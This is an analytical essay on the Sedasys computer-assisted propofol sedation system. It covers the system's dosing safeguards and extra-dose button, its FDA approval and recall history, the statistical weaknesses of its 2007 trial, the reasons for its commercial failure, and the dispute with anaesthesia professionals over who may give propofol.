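The main benefit of this arrangement is that when a finger clip slipped or a patient dropped the handset, Sedasys would give less propofol or refuse an increase. A simple BIS controller, by contrast, can give more propofol in response to a false BIS reading. Too little propofol leaves a patient uncomfortable, which someone can correct within minutes. Sedasys could make that error by itself, but giving too much usually required a human decision first.

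The pump could still stop too late, and a falsely reassuring reading would have let the infusion continue. The FDA states that the design does not prevent blood oxygen from falling.

It is unclear who wanted the limit. NCSES's *Case study*, from the statistics centre of the US National Science Foundation, calls it a safety measure the company added to win approval. The FDA's account only partly supports this, because the remedies it lists after refusing the machine in 2010 concern user training and the presence of an anaesthesia professional, not the dosing software. The limit may predate the refusal, since the company met the FDA six times between 2002 and 2004, before the main trials.

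### The extra-dose button

The rules for the infusion were cautious, but Sedasys also had a button that gave an extra dose on demand for brief discomfort, such as when the endoscope goes round a bend in the bowel. The FDA calls this both a PRN ("as needed") dose and a bolus, which is a single dose given quickly.

Each press gave 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, and the pump delivered it at 450 millilitres an hour. Propofol contains 10 milligrams in each millilitre. For a patient of 70 kg:

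Dose = 0.25 mg/kg × 70 kg = 17.5 mg

Pump speed = 450 mL/h × 10 mg/mL = 4,500 mg/h = 1.25 mg/s

Time = 17.5 mg ÷ 1.25 mg/s = 14 seconds

During those 14 seconds propofol enters the vein about 14 times as fast as it does at the highest initial infusion rate. The machine then blocked another press for 90 seconds. If someone pressed the button every time it became available, the average rate from the button alone would be:

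0.25 mg/kg ÷ 1.5 min = 0.167 mg/kg/min = 167 µg/kg/min

This is more than twice the cap on the initial infusion, and the infusion could be running at the same time.

| Source of propofol | µg/kg/min | Milligrams a minute at 70 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion at the initial cap | 75 | 5.3 |
| Extra dose every 90 seconds | 167 | 11.7 |
| Both together | 242 | 16.9 |
| Label range for surgery under general anaesthesia | 100 to 200 | 7 to 14 |

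(The figure of 167 assumes that the 90 seconds ran from the start of each dose. If they ran from the end, a press was possible every 104 seconds and the rate falls to 144 µg/kg/min, still almost twice the cap.)

In the standard model of how propofol spreads through the body, the drug's eventual level in the blood is proportional to the infusion rate. Going from 75 to 242 µg/kg/min would therefore more than triple that level, given enough time. A colonoscopy is too short for that, but ten minutes at both limits would still put about 175 milligrams into a 70 kg patient, on top of the loading dose. In the main trial, the average colonoscopy patient sedated with Sedasys received 105 milligrams in total.

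The 90-second block was also shorter than the roughly two minutes propofol takes to peak, so a clinician could press again before seeing the full effect of the last press. The machine required a three-minute wait for ordinary rate increases.

The alarms did not block the button either. If a patient had low blood oxygen, had stopped breathing or no longer answered the handset, Sedasys stopped its own infusion and warned the clinician about giving an extra dose, but it would still give one if the clinician pressed the button. The FDA called this feature "noteworthy" and confirmed that only the time since the last press could prevent another dose.

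Egan describes Sedasys as giving propofol "by infusion only (no boluses)", which contradicts the FDA's description. The FDA repeatedly calls the pump's 14-second dose a bolus. That dose could be counted as a very fast infusion, but its speed and size affect a patient's breathing whatever it is called. The FDA's description is more reliable because it comes from the application file and includes the pump settings.

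Clinicians used the button often, but apparently with restraint. In the trial they pressed it at least once in 267 of 347 colonoscopies (77%). It supplied 27% of all the propofol these patients received, an average of 28 mg, or between one and two presses for a 70 kg person. So the arithmetic above describes what the machine would have allowed, not what teams normally did. But safety limits exist for abnormal cases, such as a restless patient with a hurried team, and in those cases the cap of 75 µg/kg/min gave less protection than it appears to.

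Blocking the button during an alarm would also have had drawbacks. Alarms can be false, and a patient in pain who moves suddenly with an endoscope in the bowel is in some danger. A compromise would have been to block it only during apnoea, very low oxygen or loss of response, when more propofol is hardest to justify.

### From Scott Laboratories to a handful of hospitals

Sedasys began at Scott Laboratories, an American company that published its first patent in 1999. According to GoodIP, a patent database, Randall Hickle is an inventor on 155 of the company's 179 patent applications. Another patent listing, TREA, lists Hickle's patents on drug delivery during medical procedures under Scott Laboratories, and one by a different inventor under Ethicon Endo-Surgery. Ethicon, a Johnson and Johnson company, developed the machine for sale.

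Ethicon took more than eleven years to win FDA approval for Sedasys. In February 2002 it asked the agency how it would regulate such a device. The FDA put Sedasys in Class III, the highest-risk class, so it needed premarket approval, the agency's most demanding route to market. Ethicon ran the main trial in 2007 and applied for approval in March 2008. The FDA (2011) dates its refusal to 26 February 2010. Regulators in Europe and Canada approved Sedasys in May 2010, and the FDA gave conditional approval on 3 May 2013.

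After the FDA approved Sedasys, hospitals had to wait another 17 months for its launch. Johnson & Johnson promised only a limited introduction, starting in 2014, in its press release *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013). Within eight weeks of the approval, the company asked the FDA to accept changes to the hardware, firmware and software, and a new factory in Tijuana, Mexico. The agency agreed in June 2014, according to the copy of its record in Beudamed's *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*. On 7 October it approved the protocol for a required post-approval study, according to a later Beudamed entry. The NCSES dates the launch to 13 October.

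Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle was the first American user, according to Becker's ASC's *Virginia Mason Medical Center gastroenterologists use Sedasys system for propofol delivery*. Few others followed, although the company had estimated that 15 million people in the United States were candidates for the procedures Sedasys was approved for. Gizmodo puts the number of hospitals using it at four by mid-2015, while AORN's *The Next-Generation Anesthesia Machines* gives five. One of them was ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, where a gastroenterologist told AORN that patients used to spend more than an hour in recovery after a procedure of 20 to 30 minutes.

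On 12 May 2015, the Americus Times-Recorder published *Sedation device could replace doctors*, a report from Toledo that described Sedasys as the leading edge of a wave of automation in hospitals.

### The recall of May 2015

Ethicon began a recall the next day. Hospitals had been cleaning the machine with methods not in its instructions, which had degraded the control unit's plastic. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in a database that investigative journalists built from FDA data, lists the recall as Class I. The FDA reserves that class for faults with a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death.

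A recall can be a correction or a warning as well as a return of machines to the factory. Ethicon wrote to its customers on 27 May, asking them to tell their staff, return a form within three business days, keep the notice on display, and call the company if they had concerns about the condition of their units. It did not ask them to stop using the machines. In July, according to Beudamed, the FDA approved a change to the manual warning users against quaternary ammonium compounds, which are common ingredients of hospital disinfectants.

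The recall was a failure of design or testing, because a machine for an endoscopy unit has to withstand whatever the cleaning staff use on it. But it had nothing to do with the dosing rules, and a change to the manual addressed the cause. The recall also provides a rough check on how widely Sedasys was used. The FDA described the distribution as nationwide but named only Ohio, Rhode Island, Texas and Washington, which is consistent with a total of four or five hospitals.

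The recall does not seem to have ended the product. Ethicon was still working on it seven months later, in December 2015, when it asked the FDA to approve software changes. One addressed a wireless driver fault that made the bedside unit shut down, and another concerned blood pressure readings. According to Beudamed, the FDA approved the changes on 15 March 2016. Johnson and Johnson gave up on the machine that same month.

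### The end of sales

The announcement surprised the trade press. In *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, Gapinski quotes a spokesperson saying that Ethicon had "made the decision to exit the Sedasys business" to concentrate on high-growth products. Johnson and Johnson was cutting about 3,000 jobs in its medical device business at the time. The statement does not mention safety or any FDA action.

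Other reports attributed the withdrawal to weak sales. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* cites a company insider for this, and Popular Science wrote that nobody wanted to buy the machine. These accounts are compatible with the company's, since a product in only four or five hospitals is an obvious candidate for cuts, but neither explains why hospitals did not buy it. Sedasys had been on the American market for about 17 months, as long as it had taken to get from approval to launch.

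The parts stayed listed for longer. AccessGUDID's *DEVICE*, an entry in the US registry of medical devices, gives June 2017 as the discontinuation date for the packaged Sedasys blood pressure cuffs. Another AccessGUDID entry lists August 2017 for the cable that joined the two units. Ethicon may have been supplying hospitals that still had the machine, or it may have been slow to update the registry.

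### What became of the approval

When a company stops selling a device, the approval does not lapse, so the company or a new owner could in principle start selling it again. Nobody may sell the device under an approval that the FDA has withdrawn. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, the agency must offer the approval holder an informal hearing before it issues a withdrawal order, and it may first ask an advisory committee about scientific questions. One ground for withdrawal is that the data behind the approval have proved unreliable.

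Only the first of these happened in March 2016. The FDA approved changes to the software that month, so the approval was still in force.

The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* now lists Scott Laboratories as the holder of the Sedasys approval, so the rights seem to have gone back to the inventor's company after Ethicon left. Scott Laboratories was still interested in the field, as GoodIP lists a patent application from it, published in 2016, for a sedation system "providing enhanced safety". But no second launch followed. The FDA had required two studies of whether trained teams could use Sedasys safely in ordinary practice, and its database marks both as "Terminated".

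At some point the approval itself ended. Innolitics' copy of the FDA's record, *SEDASYS COMPUTER-ASSISTED PERSONALIZED SEDATION SYSTEM*, lists the decision code APWD. Beudamed's *Aortic Valve, Prosthesis, Percutaneously Delivered*, a record for an artificial heart valve, spells out the same code as "Approved (Withdrawn)".

The code has no date or reason attached, and it does not show whether the FDA acted on its own or the holder gave the approval up. It is much more likely that the holder gave it up. The FDA closed the recall in May 2016, after sales had ended, and an approval brings continuing duties that are hard to justify for a machine nobody is making. Johnson and Johnson stopped selling Sedasys while the FDA still allowed it to, and the withdrawal in the record came afterwards, so the regulator did not take the device off the market.

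## The view that the safety evidence was too thin

Doubts about Sedasys's safety could still have stalled it by delaying approval and making hospitals wary. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the main objections that the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), a leading critic, raised in its letter to the FDA: there was too little safety data, the machine was limited in how it measured blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and it could neither prevent a patient from losing consciousness nor manage an unconscious patient.

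### The clinical objections

Loss of consciousness is the most serious of these concerns. The ASA and the nurse anaesthetists' association warned in a joint statement, quoted in Relias Media's *Joint statement addresses propofol administration*, that propofol can cause "rapid, profound changes" in how deeply a patient is sedated and that no antidote can reverse them. They said that ignoring the rule that only people trained in general anaesthesia should give the drug "could put patients at increased risk of significant injury or death".

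Sedasys could respond to an overdose by stopping the pump, raising the oxygen flow and sounding an alarm, but only the endoscopy team could lift the patient's chin or hold a mask over their face. Yet the machine's purpose was to let teams without training in general anaesthesia give propofol. The American Society of Anesthesiologists also holds that a team should not continue a procedure while the patient is more deeply sedated than intended, so a serious alarm could mean stopping a colonoscopy partway through.

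Some critics doubted that moderate sedation would be enough. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, argue that endoscopists often need deep sedation to finish the procedure, which would expose Sedasys users to unexpected airway problems. If so, users would be constantly tempted to press the extra-dose button. But in the main trial, colonoscopy patients on Sedasys had an average alertness score of 4.3 out of 5, and their doctors rated the sedation 92 out of 100. The claim that deep sedation is often needed therefore looks too strong for routine procedures in fairly healthy people.

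The complaint about monitoring is weaker. Mahmoud and Mason point out that Sedasys's monitors matched the ASA's standards for basic anaesthetic monitoring. The test of responsiveness is easier to criticise. An FDA advisory panel concluded that clinicians should look at a variety of signs, not only a purposeful response, when deciding whether a patient needs more sedative, according to Pink Sheet's *Purposeful Response Not Adequate To Measure Depth Of Sedation, Panel Says*. Sedasys combined its responsiveness test with other monitors, but it could not detect snoring or a chest straining against a blocked airway.

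Whether there was too little safety data depends on the trials.

### The early studies

Ethicon first tried prototypes and drug doses on 60 people. It then ran two feasibility studies, one in the United States and one in Belgium, with 48 patients each. An anaesthesiologist operated the machine for the first half of the patients, and an endoscopist and nurse operated it for the second half while an anaesthesiologist stood by.

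The main measure, here and in the later trial, was a desaturation score. It counts episodes in which blood oxygen stays below 90% for more than 15 seconds, and combines how far it falls with how long it stays down. If S is the oxygen reading, the score for an episode is roughly:

score = ∫ (90 − S) dt

A fall to 85% that lasts a minute scores 5 × 60 = 300. A patient who never has such an episode scores zero.

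The average score was 6 when anaesthesiologists ran the machine and 12 when endoscopy teams did (P = 0.54). This is only partly reassuring, because 48 patients in each group are too few to show that the machine was equally safe with either team. Across both studies, 37 of the 96 patients stopped breathing at some point, five had low blood oxygen, and one did not respond to a painful shoulder squeeze for two minutes. The only serious adverse event was a broken neck from a fall off a ladder, which the investigators judged unrelated. The FDA considered this enough evidence for the main trial to go ahead without an anaesthesiologist present.

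### The 2007 trial

Between March and October 2007, eight American centres randomly assigned 1,000 adults to Sedasys (496 patients) or to usual care (504). Usual care meant midazolam and an opioid at each centre's normal doses. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia managed the sedation under a gastroenterologist's direction. Everyone knew which method each patient was getting. The trial excluded people with a body mass index of 35 or more or with sleep apnoea, and anyone whose procedure was likely to take more than 45 minutes.

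| Result | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, usual care | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Average desaturation score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with desaturation | 18 (5%) | 56 (15%) | 17 (12%) | 24 (17%) |
| Lowest oxygen reading | 72% | 39% | 53% | 68% |
| Longest desaturation | 133 seconds | 335 seconds | 97 seconds | 199 seconds |
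| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 127 (35%) | 119 (33%) | 52 (38%) | 57 (40%) |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

*Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy* (Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues, 2011) reported the trial with both procedures combined, which gives desaturation scores of 23.6 for Sedasys and 88.0 for usual care (P = 0.028). When the procedures are separated, the difference was statistically significant in colonoscopy (P = 0.004) but not in upper endoscopy, where the doctor passes the tube through the mouth into the stomach (P = 0.315). The case for upper endoscopy was therefore much weaker than the combined figure suggests. The lowest oxygen reading of any Sedasys patient, 53%, also came from the upper endoscopy group.

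Sedasys patients stopped breathing about as often as patients given usual care, but fewer of them had low blood oxygen. The most likely reason is that Sedasys automatically raised the oxygen flow well before blood oxygen fell far enough to count as desaturation. The trial required at least 2 litres a minute in both groups, but in the usual care group someone had to notice the fall and turn up the flow. Shorter pauses in breathing may also have helped, since the longest lasted 124 seconds with Sedasys and 175 with usual care. The trial is therefore good evidence that the machine kept blood oxygen up, but little evidence that patients breathed better. A hospital could probably get part of this benefit by giving more oxygen with the older drugs.

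The desaturation score is also a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the harm people care about. Blood oxygen fell in 115 patients across the two groups, and none of them suffered a serious adverse event as a result. Less desaturation should mean less brain injury in the long run, but the trial's data can't be used to estimate how much less.

Some of the other results need caution because nobody was blinded. Adverse event reports depend on staff's judgement, unlike oximeter readings. Staff recorded low blood oxygen as an adverse event in 28 of the 80 usual care patients in whom oximeters detected it (35%), but in only one of the 35 such Sedasys patients (3%). Some of the falls in oxygen in the usual care group were very deep and long, which may explain part of this gap, but staff may also have been readier to blame the older drugs. The doctors' preference for Sedasys (92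 out of 100 in colonoscopy, compared with 76) may be biased for the same reason.

Ethicon paid for the trial. Pambianco and three co-authors had consulting agreements with the company, and the fifth author worked there. The FDA notes that none of the eight investigators had a financial interest that was disclosable under its rules. Both can be true because those rules do not cover every payment.

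### Two centres with most of the low oxygen

The results varied enormously from one centre to another. The FDA published the scores for each centre, so it is possible to separate the two worst from the other six. For colonoscopy, weighting each centre by its number of patients gives:

| Centres | Average score, Sedasys | Average score, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| The two with the highest scores | 80.5 | 388.5 |
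| The other six | 1.8 | 22.5 |

The two worst centres treated about a fifth of the colonoscopy patients but accounted for 82% of the total desaturation in the usual care group. Without them, the absolute difference between Sedasys and usual care shrinks from 81 points to 21, but the relative advantage of Sedasys grows. The FDA found that the result was still statistically significant.

The direction of the result is therefore fairly certain, but its size is not. Sedasys patients at the two worst centres did worse on average than usual care patients elsewhere, so the choice of centre seems to have mattered more than the choice of method. Differences in patients, staff habits or doses could explain this. Ethicon had not standardised the doses of the older drugs, and 71 of 354 colonoscopy patients in the usual care group (20%) received 3 or 4 milligrams of midazolam, although its label advises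 no more than 2.5 in a single dose. Including these patients might have made Sedasys look better by comparison. Excluding them did not change the conclusion, however, so overdosing with midazolam probably does not explain the whole effect.

In another check, removing extreme scores strengthened the result for colonoscopy (P = 0.001) and brought upper endoscopy close to significance (P = 0.053). This shows that a few outliers did not create the benefit. But patients with extreme scores are the main concern in a safety trial, so the analysis that includes them should carry more weight.

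### Seventeen patients who went too deep

The FDA's main worry was oversedation. Twelve patients on Sedasys (2.4%) and five given usual care (1.0%) became more deeply sedated than intended, which in this trial meant a score of 1 or 0 on the alertness scale.

Chance is a possible but somewhat unlikely explanation for this. If the method made no difference, each of the 17 cases was about equally likely to occur in either group, and 12 or more would fall in the Sedasys group about 6.6% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which also counts equally unlikely results in the opposite direction, gives P = 0.09, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

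The rate of excessively deep sedation was 2.4 times as high with Sedasys, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 6.9. The data are therefore consistent with no difference, but also with several times as many patients being sedated too deeply. Propofol's steep dose response and the extra-dose button make a real increase plausible. If the true rates were 2.4% and 1.0%, a trial would need about 1,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than two and a half times as many as Ethicon enrolled.

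Five Sedasys patients reached general anaesthesia, compared with one in the other group. With so few cases, chance alone would put at least five of the six in the Sedasys group about one time in ten. The FDA's device centre still called the pattern a "serious safety signal", according to the FDA's 2011 notice of a hearing on the dispute. Ethicon replied that the episodes were brief and that none of the five patients stopped breathing or ran low on oxygen.

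Ethicon's reply is partly persuasive. It fits Green and colleagues' argument that responsiveness is a poor guide to breathing, since about a third of all patients in the trial temporarily stopped breathing and these five did not. But five patients are very weak evidence. Even if 45% of such episodes led to a pause in breathing, there would still be about a 5% chance that all five patients kept breathing.

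In colonoscopy, patients spent an average of 0.1 minutes too deeply sedated with both Sedasys and usual care. Fewer usual care patients went too deep, so their episodes probably lasted longer, as one would expect from slower drugs. The longest total was 22 minutes with usual care and 16 with Sedasys. In its warning on the Sedasys label, the FDA called the episodes "non-sustained", which understates a total of 16 minutes.

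### The rule of three

None of the 496 Sedasys patients in the trial died, was admitted to hospital or had any other serious adverse event. This is weak evidence of safety, because serious harm from sedation is rare and might not appear in a group that small.

Suppose that the true chance of a serious event is p for each patient. The chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

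(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the Sedasys trial, 3/496 is about 0.6%, or 1 in 165.

| Patients without a serious event | Highest rate compatible with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 96 | 1 in 32 |
| 496 | 1 in 165 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
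| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The figure of 1 in 165 is an upper limit, and nobody has good reason to think that Sedasys was that dangerous. But the trial could have missed a lower rate of serious harm, and this is the strongest form of the ASA's point about scarce data. A machine that seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000 would have had a 61% chance of completing this trial without seriously harming anyone. If it had been used on all 15 million Americans whom the company regarded as candidates, it would have seriously harmed about 15,000 of them.

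The limit also applies only to patients like those in the trial. The trial had nobody with a body mass index of 35 or above, but the approved indication covered ASA classes I and II without repeating that cutoff. Under the ASA's later guidance, class II includes people with a body mass index of up to 40. Obesity makes airway trouble more likely. In *Incidence of sedation-related complications with propofol use*, a higher body mass index predicted which endoscopy patients would need help with their airway.

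Still, no company could fully meet this objection before selling its product. Showing that a new way of sedating people kills fewer than 1 in 100,000 would take a trial of 300,000 patients without a single death. Evidence about very rare harm has to come from supervised use. The FDA accepted this and made approval conditional on further studies, the larger of them with 7,430 patients, enough to rule out a rescue rate above 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. However, Ethicon could have enrolled two or three times as many patients before approval and settled whether Sedasys caused more oversedation.

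### The missing comparison

No patient in the 2007 trial received propofol from an anaesthesia professional, which was the established way of giving the drug. The trial could therefore show whether Sedasys was safer than midazolam and an opioid, but not whether it was as safe as propofol given by a professional.

The FDA's device centre thought that this was the wrong comparison. Sedasys would put propofol in the hands of people whom the drug's label excluded, so the centre wanted a control group in which people trained in general anaesthesia gave propofol without the machine. Ethicon answered that it had compared Sedasys with the care it was meant to replace. Johnson and Johnson also complained that the FDA had never suggested such a control group before rejecting the machine, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*. If this is right,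 the agency held six meetings with the company before the trials without raising the point that later helped to sink the application. (This is the company's side of the story.)

When Ethicon designed the trial, the case for comparing Sedasys with the older drugs was stronger than the case against it. Few American colonoscopies then involved anaesthesia services, so most patients would otherwise have had those drugs. By 2015 more than half of outpatient colonoscopies involved anaesthesia services. For a hospital considering Sedasys after its launch, the likely alternative was often an anaesthesia professional giving propofol, and the trial had not compared Sedasys with that.

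A later trial in Japan came closer. In *Prospective, randomized, placebo‐controlled trial evaluating the efficacy and safety of propofol sedation*, Kashiwagi, Hosoe and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 272 patients to no sedation, propofol from an anaesthesiologist, or propofol from an endoscopy team using computer-assisted personalised sedation. The goal was to keep alertness scores between 2 and 4 for at least half of the readings. The endoscopy teams met this goal in 94.5% of patients and the anaesthesiologists in 88.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.116). Patients were equally satisfied with both.

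The Japanese result suggests that the machine could keep patients moderately sedated about as well as a specialist could. It does not settle the safety question, because each group had only about 90 patients and the main outcome was depth of sedation. A patient could meet the target and still spend a few dangerous minutes far below it. The Ethicon employee who co-wrote the report of the American trial also co-wrote this one. The results appeared in 2016, too late to help Sedasys.

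Specialists also need to intervene often. *Incidence of sedation-related complications with propofol use* reports that 14.4% of patients needed some help with their airway during advanced endoscopic procedures in which trained professionals gave propofol. Most needed only a chin lift, but 3.6% of all patients needed ventilation through a mask. These procedures are more demanding than a routine colonoscopy, so the figures are not a benchmark for Sedasys. They do indicate that anaesthesia professionals may contribute to safety mainly by treating airway problems rather than preventing them.

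### Propofol from trained endoscopy teams

The best reply to the ASA is the record of endoscopists and nurses who already gave propofol without any machine. Rex and colleagues (2009), in *Endoscopist-directed administration of propofol*, collected 646,080 such cases worldwide. About a third came from published studies. For the rest, the team asked every endoscopist they knew to be using the method about complications.

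| Outcome | Cases | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 4 of 646,080 | 1 in 162,000 |
| Permanent brain or nerve injury | 0 of 646,080 | Below 1 in 215,000, by the rule of three |
| Breathing tube | 11 of 646,080 | 1 in 59,000 |
| Mask ventilation, all procedures | 489 of 569,220 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Mask ventilation, upper endoscopy | 185 of 185,245 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mask ventilation, colonoscopy | 20 of 142,863 | 1 in 7,100 |

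Of the four patients who died, two had pancreatic cancer, one had severe heart muscle disease and one was severely disabled. Few patients like these would have qualified for Sedasys. Rex and colleagues estimated that using anaesthesia specialists instead would have cost $5.3 million for each year of life saved, even if the specialists had prevented every death.

The obvious weakness is how the team gathered the cases. Endoscopists who had a disaster with propofol may have given it up or not wanted to report it, and nobody checked the unpublished cases against a control group. But even if the true number of deaths were ten times as high, the rate would be only about 1 in 16,000. These numbers make it hard to maintain that propofol is too dangerous for any trained team to use without an anaesthesia professional.

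Rex and colleagues go further, saying that the death rate was lower than in published data on endoscopists using the older drugs, and similar to the rate for general anaesthesia given by anaesthesiologists. These comparisons are much less reliable because the studies cover different patients, and people having general anaesthesia are often sicker and undergoing major surgery.

The series also involved no Sedasys machines. It shows that selected, experienced teams can give propofol by hand with few disasters, which is relevant because Sedasys also had a team in the room. The series does not establish whether a newly trained team would do as well with a pump making some of the decisions. The machine might make sedation safer by detecting trouble sooner, or less safe if the nurse watched the patient less closely because the pump could stop itself. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion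 Sedation* provides some evidence from routine use, counting eight cases of mask ventilation with computer-assisted sedation and describing the complication rate as low.

At the worldwide rates, about 0.2 cases of mask ventilation would be expected among the Sedasys patients in the 2007 trial. The FDA mentions only one patient who needed it, in the usual care group. The trial is therefore consistent with Sedasys being as safe as a trained team working by hand. But even if the machine had made mask ventilation ten times as common, there would still have been a 15% chance of seeing no cases among the Sedasys patients.

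The difference between the two procedures is also awkward for the FDA. The agency relied mainly on the colonoscopy results because colonoscopies take longer and it expected them to reveal more problems with sedation. But in the worldwide series, mask ventilation was about seven times as common in upper endoscopy as in colonoscopy. In the trial, 12% of Sedasys patients ran low on oxygen during upper endoscopy, compared with 5% during colonoscopy. The FDA approved Sedasys for upper endoscopy even though Ethicon had failed to show a clear benefit in that procedure. At the advisory panel's meeting in 2009, someone had proposed leaving upper endoscopy out, but nobody seconded the idea.

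Medical societies drew different conclusions from the evidence on non-anaesthetists giving propofol. *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* reports that four American societies for stomach, bowel and liver specialists support its use by trained teams under strict protocols, with capnography and with anaesthesia professionals for high-risk patients. In August 2010 the FDA refused a petition from the American College of Gastroenterology to remove the warning that restricts who may give the drug. The FDA called the warning "warranted and appropriate in light of the significant risks" in its letter, quoted in the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010). The agency also thought the risks justified the extra cost of an anaesthesiologist.

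### Approval on the same evidence

The advisory panel had voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions in May 2009. Its members liked the extra monitoring and the automatic oxygen, but they worried about oversedation, the mixed doses in the control group, the small number of centres and the surrogate endpoint. The FDA's device centre refused approval on the same evidence in February 2010. It objected in particular that nobody had tested whether Ethicon's training programme would enable ordinary endoscopy teams to handle oversedation. Ethicon said that the trial had done this, because the investigators had received the training and their patients came to no serious harm. The rule of three also limits this argument, because the absence of serious harm in a trial of that size does not rule out a low rate of it.

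By February 2012 the FDA had changed its mind and told Ethicon that Sedasys was approvable. The 2007 trial was still the main evidence, but there were new safeguards. An independent body had designed a new training course with simulated emergencies, and an anaesthesia professional would have to be immediately available on site. The agency acknowledged that it did not yet know whether the course was an adequate substitute for hands-on experience.

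This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty. If an overdose causes lasting harm only when nobody rescues the patient in time, a skilled rescuer nearby reduces the danger even when the overdose rate is unknown. But the FDA did eventually accept the evidence, so its thinness cannot be the whole reason Sedasys failed. It much better explains the delay of more than three years between refusal and approval, and the conditions attached to the approval.

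## The view that anaesthesia professionals blocked a competitor

The anaesthesia professionals who raised safety objections to Sedasys also stood to lose work if it succeeded. Several journalists therefore accused a well-paid profession of keeping out a cheaper substitute through safety arguments and lobbying. There is plenty of evidence that anaesthesia professionals opposed Sedasys and circumstantial evidence that they did so partly to protect their income, but little evidence that their opposition made the machine fail.

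### The accusation

*Robots vs. Anesthesiologists* (Kaplan, 2013) reproduces the opening of a September 2013 Wall Street Journal article. The article described anaesthesiologists as among the highest-paid physicians, with a long history of fighting people who tried to cut costs in their specialty. According to the article, Sedasys could take them out of the room and eliminate "a big source of income".

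In the Washington Post article *New machine could one day replace anesthesiologists*, Frankel (2015) wrote that anaesthesiologists had tried to stop Sedasys and "lobbied against it for years". Frankel put their median salary at $277,000 a year. When a patient in Toledo asked a family friend, an anaesthesiologist, about the machine, the friend replied, "That's going to replace me."

After Johnson and Johnson gave up on Sedasys, some writers also blamed the profession. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* called the ASA's campaign one reason for the slow adoption and said the society had already achieved its aim by the time it backed down. Gizmodo's headline was *Robot Anesthesiologists Lose Their Jobs Because of Humans*, but the article blames only poor sales.

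The accusation in these accounts seems to rest largely on two newspaper articles, one in the Wall Street Journal and one in the Washington Post. Becker's ASC's *Anesthesiologists Battle Cost-Saving Colonoscopy Sedation Device* summarises the Journal article, and Tobe's *SEDASYS, a robotic anesthesiologist* repeats the prices in that summary. MishTalk's *Future of Medicine*, a post on an economics blog, quotes the Journal article but credits it to the New York Times. Gizmodo credits the Washington Post, and Engadget gives the same prices as Frankel's Post article.

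### The older dispute over propofol

Well before the FDA considered Sedasys, anaesthesia professionals were arguing about who may give propofol. In April 2004 the ASA and the nurse anaesthetists' association issued the *AANA-ASA Joint Position Statement Regarding Propofol Administration*, which backed the restriction in the drug's label.

The ASA's own statement, first approved six months later, is less strict. The American Society of Anesthesiologists considers an anaesthesiologist's involvement optimal, but where this is not possible it accepts other staff who are qualified to rescue a patient from general anaesthesia. (The current text dates from 2019, so the original wording may have been different.)

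The American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the FDA on 28 June 2005 to remove the restriction from the label, according to the FDA docket *Remove from the Labeling for Propofol (Diprivan) the Warning* (2005). Douglas Rex, a former president of the college who later led the worldwide study of endoscopists giving propofol, made the safety case in AORN's *Dueling Over Propofol*. His team had followed 28,697 cases in which nurses gave the drug. In 42 of them, about 1 in 680, the patient needed help with ventilation. None needed a breathing tube, died or suffered brain or nerve damage.

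An FDA advisory committee discussed the petition that November. The only witnesses were three anaesthesiologists, who all supported the warning, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005). One was the society's immediate past president, and another had until recently been a member of the committee. The third, Marc Koch, was chief executive of Somnia, which supplied anaesthesia services to doctors' offices and outpatient surgery centres. Somnia would have faced more competition if endoscopists had been free to give propofol themselves.

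While the FDA was considering the petition, four American societies of gut and liver specialists published a joint *Position statement* (2009). They counted 460,651 cases in which non-anaesthesiologists had given propofol for endoscopy, with three deaths, all in patients already seriously ill. For healthy patients having routine procedures, the societies called propofol given by an anaesthesiologist "very costly, with no demonstrated improvement in patient safety".

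"No demonstrated improvement" is weaker than it sounds, because the societies acknowledged that nobody had directly compared the two ways of giving propofol. They also gave their conclusion on cost and benefit the second-lowest of eight evidence grades. Two of the authors were paid consultants to Ethicon, including John Vargo, who co-wrote the report of the 2007 Sedasys trial.

The two sides were closer on clinical matters than their public statements suggest. The gastroenterologists wanted endoscopists to complete lectures, an exam, practice in opening airways and ventilating by mask, simulated emergencies and supervised cases before giving propofol on their own. Both sides agreed that someone in the room must be able to rescue the patient, but they disagreed about whether a short course could teach this.

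The FDA denied the petition in August 2010, after five years. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists, the agency noted that the warning was consistent with the society's recommendations and did not accept that the warning unduly restricted gastroenterologists.

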